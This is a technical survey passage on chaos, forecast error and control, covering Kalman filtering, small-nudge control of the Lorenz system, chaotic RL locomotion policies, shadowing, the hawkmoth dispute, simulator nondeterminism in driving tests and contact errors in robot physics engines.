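The Kalman filter for $a = 5$ gains information at exactly this rate. Before each reading, the variance of its forecast is $25 \times 0.96r$, or $24r$, and the reading reduces it to $0.96r$. This cuts the typical error by a factor of five, which corresponds to $\log_2 5$ bits. In the steady state, a noisier sensor provides the same number of bits per reading, but the typical error is larger.

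The theorem sets a minimum information rate for every policy, however well trained. Only bits about the growing directions count towards it, so a camera that sends millions of bits per second may still fall short if one pixel covers several millimetres of shelf. Noise on the connection makes the requirement harder to meet. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that every growing direction then needs its own reliable stream of messages. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (2013) proves a related limit for readings that reach the controller through noisy relays.

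Most real systems are nonlinear, but the same sum applies to a system's linear approximation near a resting point. However, *Invariance Properties* stresses that holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems in a nonlinear system, though similar methods solve all three in a linear one.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

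A chaotic system amplifies deliberate pushes as readily as errors. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a control method that exploits this. A chaotic system's path passes close to infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, so the system follows one for a while and then drifts away to another. In their method, the controller waits until the state comes near a chosen orbit, then slightly changes an adjustable parameter so that the next state lands closer to that orbit.

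The rule $x' = cx(1-x)$ with $c = 3.9$ is a simple example of a chaotic system that small adjustments can control. It has a fixed value, $x \approx 0.744$, which would repeat forever if $x$ hit it exactly. A small deviation $e$ from that value becomes about $-1.9e$ at the next step. Raising $c$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises the next value by about $0.19\delta$, so $\delta = 10e$ approximately cancels the deviation. Once $x$ comes within 0.001 of the fixed value, changing $c$ by about 0.25% is enough to keep it there. After that, the controller only has to deal with noise. If only smaller changes to $c$ are allowed, the controller has to wait longer for $x$ to come close enough by chance.

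In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested whether small nudges could keep Lorenz's 1963 system on one of its two lobes when the controller has only noisy readings. They treated one simulation as reality. Every eight time steps, the controller received readings of the three variables, each with a typical error of 1.4. It estimated the system's state from these readings using an *ensemble Kalman filter*, a version of the Kalman filter that represents uncertainty with several slightly different states, in this case three. This reduced the typical error to 0.32.

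The controller then ran a forecast from each of the three states. If any forecast switched lobes, the controller nudged the "real" system at each of the next seven steps, along the line between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Nudges in random directions were ineffective. Without control, the system would have switched lobes after a couple of hundred steps on average. With nudges of size 0.05 and forecasts of 301 steps, it stayed on its lobe for the full 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 experiments. In some versions the nudges were only about 3 per cent of the sensor error. Although the controller forecast only 301 steps ahead, an observer who knew it was running could have forecast the lobe for about 27 times as long.

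The forecasts still had to be long enough for the control to work. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy* (Nagai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares Miyoshi and Sun's success rates with those of *model predictive control*, a standard engineering method that repeatedly searches for the best sequence of pushes over the forecast period, applies the start of it, and searches again. The table shows the percentage of 40 experiments in which each method kept the system on its lobe.

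| Size of nudge | Method | 113-step forecast | 226-step forecast | 301-step forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ensemble nudges | 0 | 55 | 97.5 |
| 0.05 | Model predictive control | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.1 | Ensemble nudges | 0 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | Model predictive control | 40 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.3 | Ensemble nudges | 0 | 40 | 72.5 |
| 0.3 | Model predictive control | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Longer forecasts and stronger pushes can partly substitute for each other. Model predictive control succeeded every time with forecasts of only 19 to 57 steps, provided it could push by 0.4 or more per step. That is a large push, because the uncontrolled system moves by only about 0.96 in a step. The comparison with the ensemble method is also uneven, because model predictive control acted at every step, whereas the ensemble method acted only when a forecast gave warning. Miyoshi and Sun found that unnecessary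 pushes, made after a false alarm, were harmless when small but reduced the success rate when they exceeded about 0.2.

The method also depends on how well the ensemble's spread reflects the uncertainty in its forecasts. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that the method worked only with inflation, which artificially increases that spread. Without inflation, the three forecasts were probably too similar to include both a run that switches and a run that does not.

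A controller can sometimes succeed with corrections smaller than the disturbances. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), disturbances of up to 0.080 acted on a version of Lorenz's system, and corrections of at most 0.055 were enough to keep it out of a state that the controller had to avoid. The controller keeps the system inside a *safe set*, made up of states from which an allowed correction can always return it to the set, whatever the disturbance. It doesn't try to make the system follow a particular path. The motion inside the set stays chaotic, so a forecaster could predict only that the system will avoid the unwanted state.

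Several groups hope to use such methods on the weather. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) prevented extreme events in a larger toy model with only partial observations. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) used a realistic weather model with a 5 km grid. Every hour for three days, their controller used a one-hour forecast from 100 ensemble members to choose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The best places were about 250 km from the storm's centre. Removing vapour there weakened the storm in five of six settings, all except the one that allowed intervention in the fewest places. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km², compared with roughly 100,000 km² in an earlier study of ocean cooling.

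Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone can control a cyclone. The required drop in humidity corresponds to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50 per cent, at locations that change from hour to hour. Control was also easier in their simulation because the observations covered every second grid point every hour, far more densely than real ones, and the controller's forecasts came from the same model as the storm. A real controller would also face model error. More recently, Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama (2026) steered a simulation of the 2018 typhoon Jebi towards a chosen pressure pattern in *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model*.

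### Policies that create chaos

Feedback can also make a system less predictable than it was without control. In 2024, Young and Pugeault measured Lyapunov exponents in seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks were to move a point to a target, balance a pole on a cart, and swing the pole up before balancing it. The other four were to make a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and to make a "cheetah" run. The walker and the cheetah each had 18 state variables. For every task, the researchers trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, and repeated the training three times. They compared these policies with a controller that took no action, whose largest exponent was zero in every task.

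In the simple tasks, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 made the exponent negative, as good feedback should, but Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos. Every algorithm produced chaos in all four complex tasks. In one example, walkers that started with torso angles a thousandth of a degree apart were moving quite differently after 50 steps.

The passive baseline shows that the robot's body is not chaotic when left alone, but this is not evidence that learning causes the chaos, since a limp robot on the floor has little opportunity to amplify small differences. A hand-designed walking controller would have been a more informative comparison, because walking involves repeated contact with the ground, and a slightly different foot position can alter each contact.

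Young and Pugeault point to the reward instead. In the simple tasks, the policy earns its reward by holding the whole system in one place. In walking, the reward depends on a few quantities, such as the torso's height, angle and speed, and controlling the rest earns no extra reward. The limbs are then outside the feedback loop in the same sense as the balancing robot's position on the floor.

This explains how a chaotic gait can still score well. With Dreamer V3, the standing task had the largest exponent of the seven tasks, 0.169 per step, and the second-highest average score, 973 out of 1,000. An operator could count on such a policy to keep the walker upright most of the time, but could not predict the angle of its left knee 200 steps later. But the average can hide bad runs. In all four complex tasks the sequence of rewards was also chaotic, and tiny changes to one walker's starting state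 produced large differences in total reward.

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer V3 trains. They used its learned simulator to predict three possible futures from each state, and penalised the policy according to how much the three differed. This lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks and raised it in the pole swing-up. The exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 in the standing task, so errors took about 11 steps to double instead of 4, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 in the walking task. The exponent stayed positive in every task except moving the point. When they added random noise to the observations, the modified policies scored better than the originals in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two.

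In a follow-up paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) address the incomplete reward directly. They train a policy as usual, run it from 128 starting states, and keep the highest-scoring run as a reference. They then train the policy further with a new reward for staying close to that run in every observed variable, including the limbs. With Soft Actor-Critic, this cut the exponent by a factor of 8 to 56 in six walker and humanoid tasks. For the walking humanoid, the exponent dropped from 0.192 to 0.003, while the average score rose slightly, partly because the robot fell over less often.

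The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction for a second algorithm, PPO, but in its own figures PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and one rose. In the humanoid tasks, PPO scored below 100 out of 1,000 even before the extra training, so its low exponents there mean little, because a robot that has fallen over is easy to predict. All the exponents in the study remained above zero. The method may also work poorly from starting states unlike those of the reference run, or when the sensors miss part of the state.

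Other researchers build stability into the reward. Andrejev (2026), in *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, trains a policy to keep a pendulum upright when it can only move the pivot up and down. Rapid vibration is known to achieve this, but an ordinary reward gives a failing policy no signal that vibration would have worked. The Lyapunov exponent, averaged over a short window, provides that signal because it falls whenever the motion becomes more stable. For systems that are chaotic before any policy acts, *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) proposes training on the whole distribution of possible scores, because the average can be misleading in such systems.

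Young and Pugeault did all of this work in simulation. On a real robot, play in the joints, delayed motor responses and soft feet could each damp or magnify small differences, so a policy with a low exponent in the simulator may be chaotic on the robot, and the reverse is also possible.

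## Errors in a simulator's equations and arithmetic

A simulator can start from exactly the right state and still go wrong, because model error puts it slightly off again at every step, and the system amplifies each of these errors from then on. Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ steps, $a$ the growth factor per step, and $\eta$ the model error that each step adds. Then $e_{n+1} = a e_n + \eta$, and after $n$ steps

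$$e_n = a^n e_0 + \eta\left(1 + a + \dots + a^{n-1}\right) = a^n e_0 + \eta\,\frac{a^n-1}{a-1}.$$

If the start on the pinball table is known perfectly ($e_0 = 0$) but the simulator adds 1 µm of error to the ball's position at every bounce, perhaps because its disks are slightly too large, then with $a = 5$ the errors after successive bounces are 1, 6, 31, 156, 781, 3,906 and 19,531 µm. After seven bounces the forecast is off by about 2 cm, the radius of a disk.

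For large $n$ the formula is close to $a^n\left(e_0 + \eta/(a-1)\right)$, so the model error eventually has the same effect as an extra starting error of $\eta/(a-1)$, which here is 0.25 µm. With a sensor error of 1 µm as well, the forecast is off by 2 cm after about six bounces. A perfect sensor would delay this by only one bounce.

The formula assumes that the errors all point the same way. If their directions are random, the typical error after seven bounces is still 1.6 cm, because the earliest errors have grown the most and the later ones are too small to cancel them. When $a$ is below 1, as it is under good feedback, the accumulated model error never exceeds $\eta/(1-a)$. In real simulators, $\eta$ varies with the state. For example, errors in friction matter only while objects touch.

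### Rounding and time steps

A simulator with the right equations still solves them only approximately. Most scientific software uses double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits, and rounds off the rest. *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi, 1987) considers a system whose errors double at each step, on a computer that keeps 50 binary digits. After about 50 steps, the computed path is unrelated to the true path from the same start.

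On the pinball table, where errors grow faster, a double-precision simulation stays accurate for about 23 bounces. A single-precision one, which keeps 24 binary digits and runs faster, stays accurate for about ten. Since an atom-sized error in the ball's position spoils the forecast after 12 bounces, double-precision rounding rarely limits a real forecast. It matters more in the long runs that researchers use to study a system's typical behaviour.

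Time-step error is usually larger than rounding error. A simulator advances in steps of, say, 0.05 seconds and approximates what happens in between. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate per second equal to its current value should reach about 2.718 after one second. Euler's method, the simplest, holds the rate fixed during each step. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds give 2.594, and twenty steps of 0.05 seconds give 2.653. Halving the step roughly halves the error, and with better methods it reduces the error further, but every extra step also adds rounding error.

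In a chaotic system, changing the step size changes the whole later path. Yao (2010), in *Computed chaos or numerical errors*, uses Lorenz's 1963 equations to argue that the statistical properties of computed solutions depend on the step size too. If so, a forecaster who relies on averages instead of the exact path should at least check that the averages stay about the same with a shorter step.

### Does a true path stay close to the computed one?

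A computed run may move far from the exact solution it was meant to follow and still stay close to a different exact solution of the same equations. Mathematicians say that this second solution *shadows* the computed run.

The rule $x' = 5x$ shows how this is possible. Suppose each computed step is wrong by at most $\eta$. Choose the true path that ends exactly where the computed run ends, and work backwards. Each step back divides the distance between the two by five and adds at most $\eta/5$, so the distance never exceeds

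$$\eta\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{\eta}{4}.$$

With errors of 1 µm per step, the shadowing path is a true path that begins up to 0.25 µm from the original start and stays within 0.25 µm of the computed run. The true path from the original start may be 2 cm away from the computed run after seven steps.

The *shadowing lemma*, due to Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen, extends this to all uniformly hyperbolic systems. In such a system, the directions in which an error can point divide into those where it grows and those where it shrinks. The number of each is the same everywhere, and the angle between the two groups never approaches zero. The shadowing path matches the computed run's start in the shrinking directions and its end in the growing ones. The lemma guarantees a shadowing path that stays within any chosen distance of the computed run for all time, provided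 the error at each step is small enough for that distance.

Few systems of practical interest are uniformly hyperbolic. Hammel and his co-authors showed that computed runs of other chaotic systems can still have shadows for long but finite times. In one later example, a computer calculated 426,000 steps with about seven decimal digits of accuracy, and a proof showed that the run stayed within 0.00001 of a true path. Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) developed a general two-part procedure in which *refinement* produces a less noisy run close to the original and *containment* proves that true paths exist nearby.

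Shadowing can fail, leaving no true path that stays close to the computed one, when errors in one direction shrink for a while and then grow. Suppose these errors halve at each of 20 steps and then double at each of the next 20, and that the computer makes an error of 1 µm at the halfway point. To match the computed path after that error, a true path would have to start about a metre away from it, because the first 20 steps shrink any initial shift about a millionfold. If the true path starts close by, it is still about 1 µm off at the halfway point, and that difference grows to about a metre by the end.

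Mathematicians call this *unstable dimension variability*, because the number of growing directions changes along the path. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) warns that a computed run of such a system may have a shadow only very briefly and then behave quite unlike the true system. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) finds this variability in a standard toy model of the atmosphere. A milder defect occurs when growing and shrinking directions line up in places. According to *Violation of hyperbolicity via unstable dimension variability* (2012), most systems with only that defect have reasonably long shadowing times.

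### What a shadow does and does not show

If a shadow exists, time averages from the simulation are close to those along some true path. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) gives this as a reason to trust simulated averages in principle, and adds that numerical studies suggest they are reliable in many systems where the shadowing lemma does not apply. *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026), however, cites a system with only two degrees of freedom in which tiny numerical noise shifted the averages by several orders of magnitude more than the size of the noise. Its author also knows of no practical way to find shadows for turbulent flows.

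Even where a shadow exists, it may be atypical. One example is the rule "double $x$ and keep the part after the decimal point". In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the computer makes no rounding error and the computed run is a true path. But a stored number has finitely many digits, so the run usually reaches zero after fifty or so steps and stays there. Paths from almost all real starting values instead wander forever.

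A shadowing path doesn't show that the forecast is correct for the actual starting state, because the path starts somewhere else. For the box on the shelf, it would show that the simulated result of the push is correct for a box in a slightly different place. The path also obeys the simulator's equations, so it can't show whether those equations describe how cardboard behaves.

### The hawkmoth dispute

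Forecasters often deal with an uncertain starting state by running the simulator from many nearby states and treating the results as probabilities. This works only if the equations are accurate enough, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about how accurate they have to be.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that slightly wrong equations can ruin the probabilities as well as the single forecast. Their example is a fish population, expressed as a fraction $x$ of its maximum. The model predicts that the next value will be $m = 4x(1-x)$. In a simplified form of their equation, the real next value is

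$$x' = m - 0.02\,m(1-m),$$

which never differs from the model's prediction by more than 0.005. Within eight steps, the model's probabilities can nevertheless be badly wrong, and a bookmaker who set odds by them could go bankrupt. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from Model-Land*, call this kind of failure the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect: a model can come arbitrarily close to the correct equations without coming close to the correct solutions. They conclude that nobody should treat a model's probabilities as real-world probabilities without checking them against real outcomes or expert judgement.

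In reply, *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) accepts that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but finds no good argument that this is common, or that small changes to equations generally do as much damage as small changes to a starting state.

The fish example can be checked by hand. From $x = 0.3$, the model gives 0.448 after eight steps and the real rule gives 0.345. If the starting value is uncertain by 0.0001 either way, the model's forecasts range from 0.42 to 0.48 and the real outcomes from 0.32 to 0.37. These ranges don't overlap, so Frigg and his co-authors are right that the model gives no probability to what actually happens.

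The result depends, however, on how narrow the starting range is. A model run that starts from 0.29963 instead of 0.3 stays within about 0.002 of the real path for all eight steps, so over that period the model error changes the forecast about as much as a starting error of 0.0004 would. If the starting value is uncertain by 0.001, the model's forecasts range from 0.19 to 0.72. That range includes the real outcome but is too wide to be much use.

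Here, a path of one model in effect shadows a path of another, which *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* calls model shadowability. That paper explains that shadowing can fail when the number of directions in which small errors grow varies, so a wider starting range won't fix every model. Running several differently built models may help if their errors differ.

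The fish model's long-run statistics are also nearly right. Its average population over many steps is 0.5, while the real average is about 0.4975. In some other models, a small error can make even the long-run forecast wrong. In the rule $x' = cx(1-x)$, the earlier example of controllable chaos, $x$ varies irregularly between about 0.16 and 0.96 when $c = 3.82$. When $c = 3.83$, a difference of only 0.3 per cent, $x$ settles into repeating 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. This sensitivity is closer to a threshold than to the fish example, because the two values of $c$ lie on either side of a boundary. Many other pairs of nearby values give similar statistics.

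Part of the dispute concerns *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if a continuous relabelling of states turns its paths into those of any slightly altered version. Many chaotic systems are not structurally stable, and defenders of the hawkmoth effect cite this as support. Nabergall and his co-authors object that we cannot infer from this how quickly forecasts separate. The fish example supports them, because its two rules are equivalent under such a relabelling, yet their forecasts separate within eight steps.

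On balance, the hawkmoth effect is real, but neither the toy examples nor the theorems show how strongly it affects a particular simulator of robots or traffic. It is most dangerous when the sensors are very accurate but the equations are not, because a forecaster is then likely to choose a range of starting states too narrow to cover the model error.

### One simulator, one input, different results

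Many modern simulators return different answers when run twice on the same input. Rounding is part of the reason, because it makes the result of an addition depend on the order of the terms. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

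The same operations in the same order produce the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone does not make results vary. But simulators split their work into threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, and the operating system decides when each one runs. Graphics processors also divide calculations among many cores, which can finish in a different order from one run to the next. The same thing happens when graphics processors run language models.

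Video game engines often set the length of each physics step to the duration of the previous frame. A busy computer therefore takes longer steps and computes a different motion. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves half a metre in a 0.05-second step, so a small change in timing can alter when and how the simulator registers a collision.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They scripted cars and pedestrians to follow fixed routes around a T-junction, without any self-driving software, and ran each of six scenes 1,000 times with a fixed physics step. They varied the computer's load by running other programs alongside the simulator. They then calculated the standard deviation of each car's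 and pedestrian's position across runs at every moment, and the table gives the largest value in each scene. The last column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs at more than 75 per cent load.

| Actors | Collision | All data | Restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
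| Two cars, one pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | below 0.000001 cm |
| Two pedestrians | No | below 0.000001 cm | below 0.000001 cm |
| Two pedestrians | Yes | below 0.000001 cm | below 0.000001 cm |

The researchers considered 1 cm acceptable because a larger spread could make it hard to tell a collision from a near miss. About five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, the position of a second car that was not involved in the collision also began to vary.

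Large deviations could also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, someone who did only 100 runs would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no large deviation.

Chance and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from thread scheduling, but they did not isolate the cause. Giving the simulator priority over other programs clearly reduced the variation under heavy load but did not remove it. Tying the simulator to a single processor core gave only a 2 per cent improvement, and the engine's settings for more repeatable behaviour made no significant difference.

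When a driving policy reacts to what it sees, small differences can change whether it passes a test. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky tests were common across two simulators and five test setups. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a neural-network driving policy ten times through each of 220 short CARLA scenarios. In 96 of them (43.6 per cent), the number of violations of at least one kind of safety rule differed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the policy and scenarios also differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

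In one CARLA scenario, another car cuts into the lane of the policy's car on a motorway. In one run, the other car sped ahead before cutting in, and a severe crash ended the test. In another, it cut in while still behind the policy's car, which had a milder collision and finished the route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different sets of violations.

Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a butterfly effect that begins with tiny differences in the other car's path. This is plausible, but CARLA also has a known fault in its collision detection that may account for some of the flakiness. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the differences come from how CARLA sets up a scene. The study also reports that the similarity of two CARLA runs falls below 10 per cent within 12 simulated seconds. Small differences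 can produce this figure, because the measure multiplies together the similarities of every observation and action so far. At 20 steps per second, an average similarity of 99.5 per cent for each observation and action is enough.

Such differences have more time to build up in longer tests. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a simulated rover that steers by camera. Its neural network takes slightly longer to process some images than others, so the rover uses different images in different runs and follows different paths. They took tests in which the rover left its track and repeatedly cut away the early part, using up to 30 runs to check whether the same failure still occurred. The shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because less could vary before the failure. The method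 also worked on an industrial lift-control system, where the simulator was deterministic and the randomness came from the control algorithm.

For driving tests, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios, ten times each, before the main experiment. Ten runs are enough to expose frequent flakiness, but they have about a 60 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty. Another approach, described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to run each test on two simulators and place more trust in results where the two agree.

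Engineers can also try to make the simulator fully repeatable by fixing its random seeds, time steps and order of operations. This makes software faults much easier to trace, but it does not make the forecast more accurate. In the motorway scenario, a repeatable simulator would return the same one of the six outcomes on every run, so engineers would not see the other five.

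## Robots and vehicles: where simulated and real outcomes separate

A simulator can give the same result on every run and still predict the wrong outcome because its rules are too simple. Much of the error comes from the rules for contact when robots handle objects, and for vehicles it often comes from the rules for how other drivers behave.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

When the arm's finger approaches the box on the shelf, it exerts no force as long as there is a gap. A path that just misses the corner of the box leaves it where it was, while a path a millimetre to the side moves it. Jankowski, Brudermüller and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pushing*, call contact dynamics inherently discontinuous for this reason. If $d$ is the gap and $f$ is the force pressing the two surfaces together, the standard rule for rigid bodies is

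$$d \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad d\,f = 0.$$

The bodies cannot overlap or pull on each other, and there is a force only when the gap is zero.

Friction adds a second switch, between sticking and slipping. In Coulomb's law of friction, the usual simplified model, a contact sticks as long as the sideways force is less than $\mu f$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $f$ is the force pressing the surfaces together. Above that limit the contact slips, and friction stays at $\mu f$. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, the 2018 study of repeated pushes, estimates $\mu$ at about 0.15 between its metal pusher and block. If such a pusher presses with 10 N, the contact sticks under a sideways force of 1.4 N and slips under 1.6 N. The contact point moves with the pusher while it sticks, but once it slips, the pusher slides along the face and the block turns differently.

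A physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, has to satisfy these conditions at every contact at once, because the force at one contact affects the others. *CLASH* (2026) explains that solving the exact problem is slow and can be numerically unstable, so engines solve a simplified version. Some replace the smooth limit on friction with a many-sided approximation. Friction may then not point exactly opposite to the sliding, which can bend the path of a simulated box. Others let bodies overlap a little and push them apart as a spring would.

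Of the two physics engines behind many robot benchmarks, MuJoCo removes an overlap between objects gradually over several time steps, whereas PhysX removes it within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

### When contact errors keep growing

A slip or a missed corner can separate two runs abruptly, but this is a threshold effect, like the edge of the shelf. If the box then slides to a stop, the difference stops growing. The difference keeps growing exponentially only if there are further contacts and their combined effect is to enlarge it, which makes the Lyapunov exponent, averaged over the contacts, positive. If successive contacts multiply a small error by 3 and 0.2 in turn, it shrinks by 40 per cent with every pair of contacts, but if the factors are 3 and 0.5, it grows by half. Each collision with a disk on Heninger's pinball table multiplies the error by at least five,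 because a round surface spreads neighbouring paths apart.

Other shapes make paths converge. Jankowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot repeatedly picks up a chess queen and puts it down. The process fails if the robot grips the queen from the top but is stable if it grips from the side, presumably because the closing fingers correct the piece's position each time. Their own method plans pushes with two arms while limiting the predicted growth in uncertainty about the object's position. The robot carried out pushes of up to 100 seconds without cameras or touch sensors.

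In the 2018 friction study, the robot pushed the block 2,000 times in a row, dragging it back to roughly the middle of the surface after each push. On three of the four surfaces, the block's starting angle tended to settle into one or two stable directions. In a simulation of the plywood surface, six different starting angles converged to a stable direction in fewer than 50 cycles. On the fourth surface, polyurethane, the angle kept increasing at a regular rate, which does not look like chaos either.

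Repeated contact alone therefore does not make a task chaotic. Walking is more likely to be chaotic, since Young and Pugeault measured positive exponents in simulated walkers.

### Repeating the same action on real hardware

The main repeated-push measurements date from 2016 and 2017, and the 2018 friction study analyses the earlier set. Physics engines have changed since then, but the measurements are still useful for showing how much real objects vary.

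In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, a robot made more than 300 different pushes, 100 times each. The standard deviation of the results was between 10 and 40 per cent of the expected motion, or 0.5 to 2 mm for a push that moves the block 5 mm on average. It varied by up to a factor of ten depending on the location, direction and speed of the push. Mostly the same pushes were the least consistent on different surfaces, so a planner could learn to avoid them.

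For the few pushes whose end points formed separate clusters, an average is a poor forecast because it can fall between two clusters, where the block rarely stops. The paper's model has this weakness because it predicts a single bell curve for each push. Its squared error was still about half that of a standard formula for pushing. The model became more accurate than the formula after roughly 100 example pushes and stopped improving before 1,000, which take about five minutes to collect. More data of the same kind would probably not have removed the remaining error.

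Better information about the starting state might have improved the predictions. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* examines 15 cm pushes on four surfaces. The pushes were identical relative to the block but started at different angles to the surface. The table shows the spread in the block's rotation and in its position along the more variable axis, then the typical error of a curve that predicts each from the starting angle.

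| Surface | Rotation: spread | Rotation: error of curve | Position: spread | Position: error of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
| ABS plastic | 3.2° | 3.0° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Delrin plastic | 1.3° | 1.3° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

The starting angle accounts for most of the apparent randomness on polyurethane but less of it on the two hard plastics, probably because hundreds of pushes over the same spot wore down the plastic.

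The researchers attribute the spread in the real paths to friction that depends on direction, as expected for wood with a grain. In their fitted model of steel on plywood, the coefficient is about 0.29 in one direction along the main axis and 0.22 in the other. When they simulated 500 pushes with ordinary friction, all the paths coincided, but with direction-dependent friction the paths fanned out much as the real ones had. A simulator with one friction coefficient would therefore have predicted a single path, with no sign that the prediction was uncertain.

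Forces are harder to predict than motion. In *Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation*, Kolbert, Chavan-Dafle and Rodriguez (2017) had a robot slide, pivot and roll objects in its grip by pressing them against a fixed surface. They compared the measurements with a rigid-contact model and with MuJoCo. The rigid model predicted the trends well. In one sliding test, it predicted a pushing force of 6 N, and the sensor measured 6.2 N. But in three identical runs, the total force on the object was similar while the forces at individual contacts differed at some moments by almost 2 N, far more than the finger sensors' uncertainty of 0.25 N. Two fingers can share a load in many ways that produce the same motion, and tiny differences in how the surfaces meet determine which one occurs.

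MuJoCo's soft contacts caused different errors. The simulated object began to slip out of the grip before it reached the surface, and in a pivoting test it turned about 0.6 radians instead of 1. Stiffer contacts reduced these errors, but making them too stiff made the simulation unstable. Kolbert and colleagues add that more tuning might have improved MuJoCo's results.

### Contact errors in current simulators

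Contact between objects is still a weak point for physics engines in 2026. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, recorded about 1,560 experiments with motion capture, including bouncing balls, sliding cubes, cloth and foam. They rebuilt 14 of their 22 types of experiment in three current engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, using measured values for properties such as friction and stiffness. No engine was accurate in all of them. Sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and deforming solids were among the worst cases. The researchers left all other settings at their defaults, so an engineer who tunes an engine for one task may get more accurate results.

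Physics engines can also produce different results for the same task. In a test in *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it hard. The arm kept hold of the object in all 90 trials with the paper's own engine and in 60 out of 90 with Isaac Sim and Genesis, but often dropped it with versions of MuJoCo. *GS-Playground* treats a firm grip as the better result, but without the same test on a real arm, nobody knows how often the object should have fallen.

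A contact error can also reverse the result of a task. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

The researchers traced such failures to PhysX's collision detection. The version in use ignored triangles smaller than about 1.7 cm² when calculating distances, so it detected overlaps between objects and thin container walls that were not touching. The typical false overlap was 21.5 mm. Removing an overlap of that size in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.4 metres per second.

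Across five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a false contact. Not all of these runs would have succeeded without it. When the researchers replayed the affected runs with the same robot commands but a gentler separation, the policy's success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent, though the policy could not respond to the changed motion in these replays. In new runs with a corrected threshold, the policy succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before. The corrected engine's ranking of five policies was also in line with their results on a real robot.

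The replays had to start from the beginning of each run because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects have touched. Restored runs drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres.

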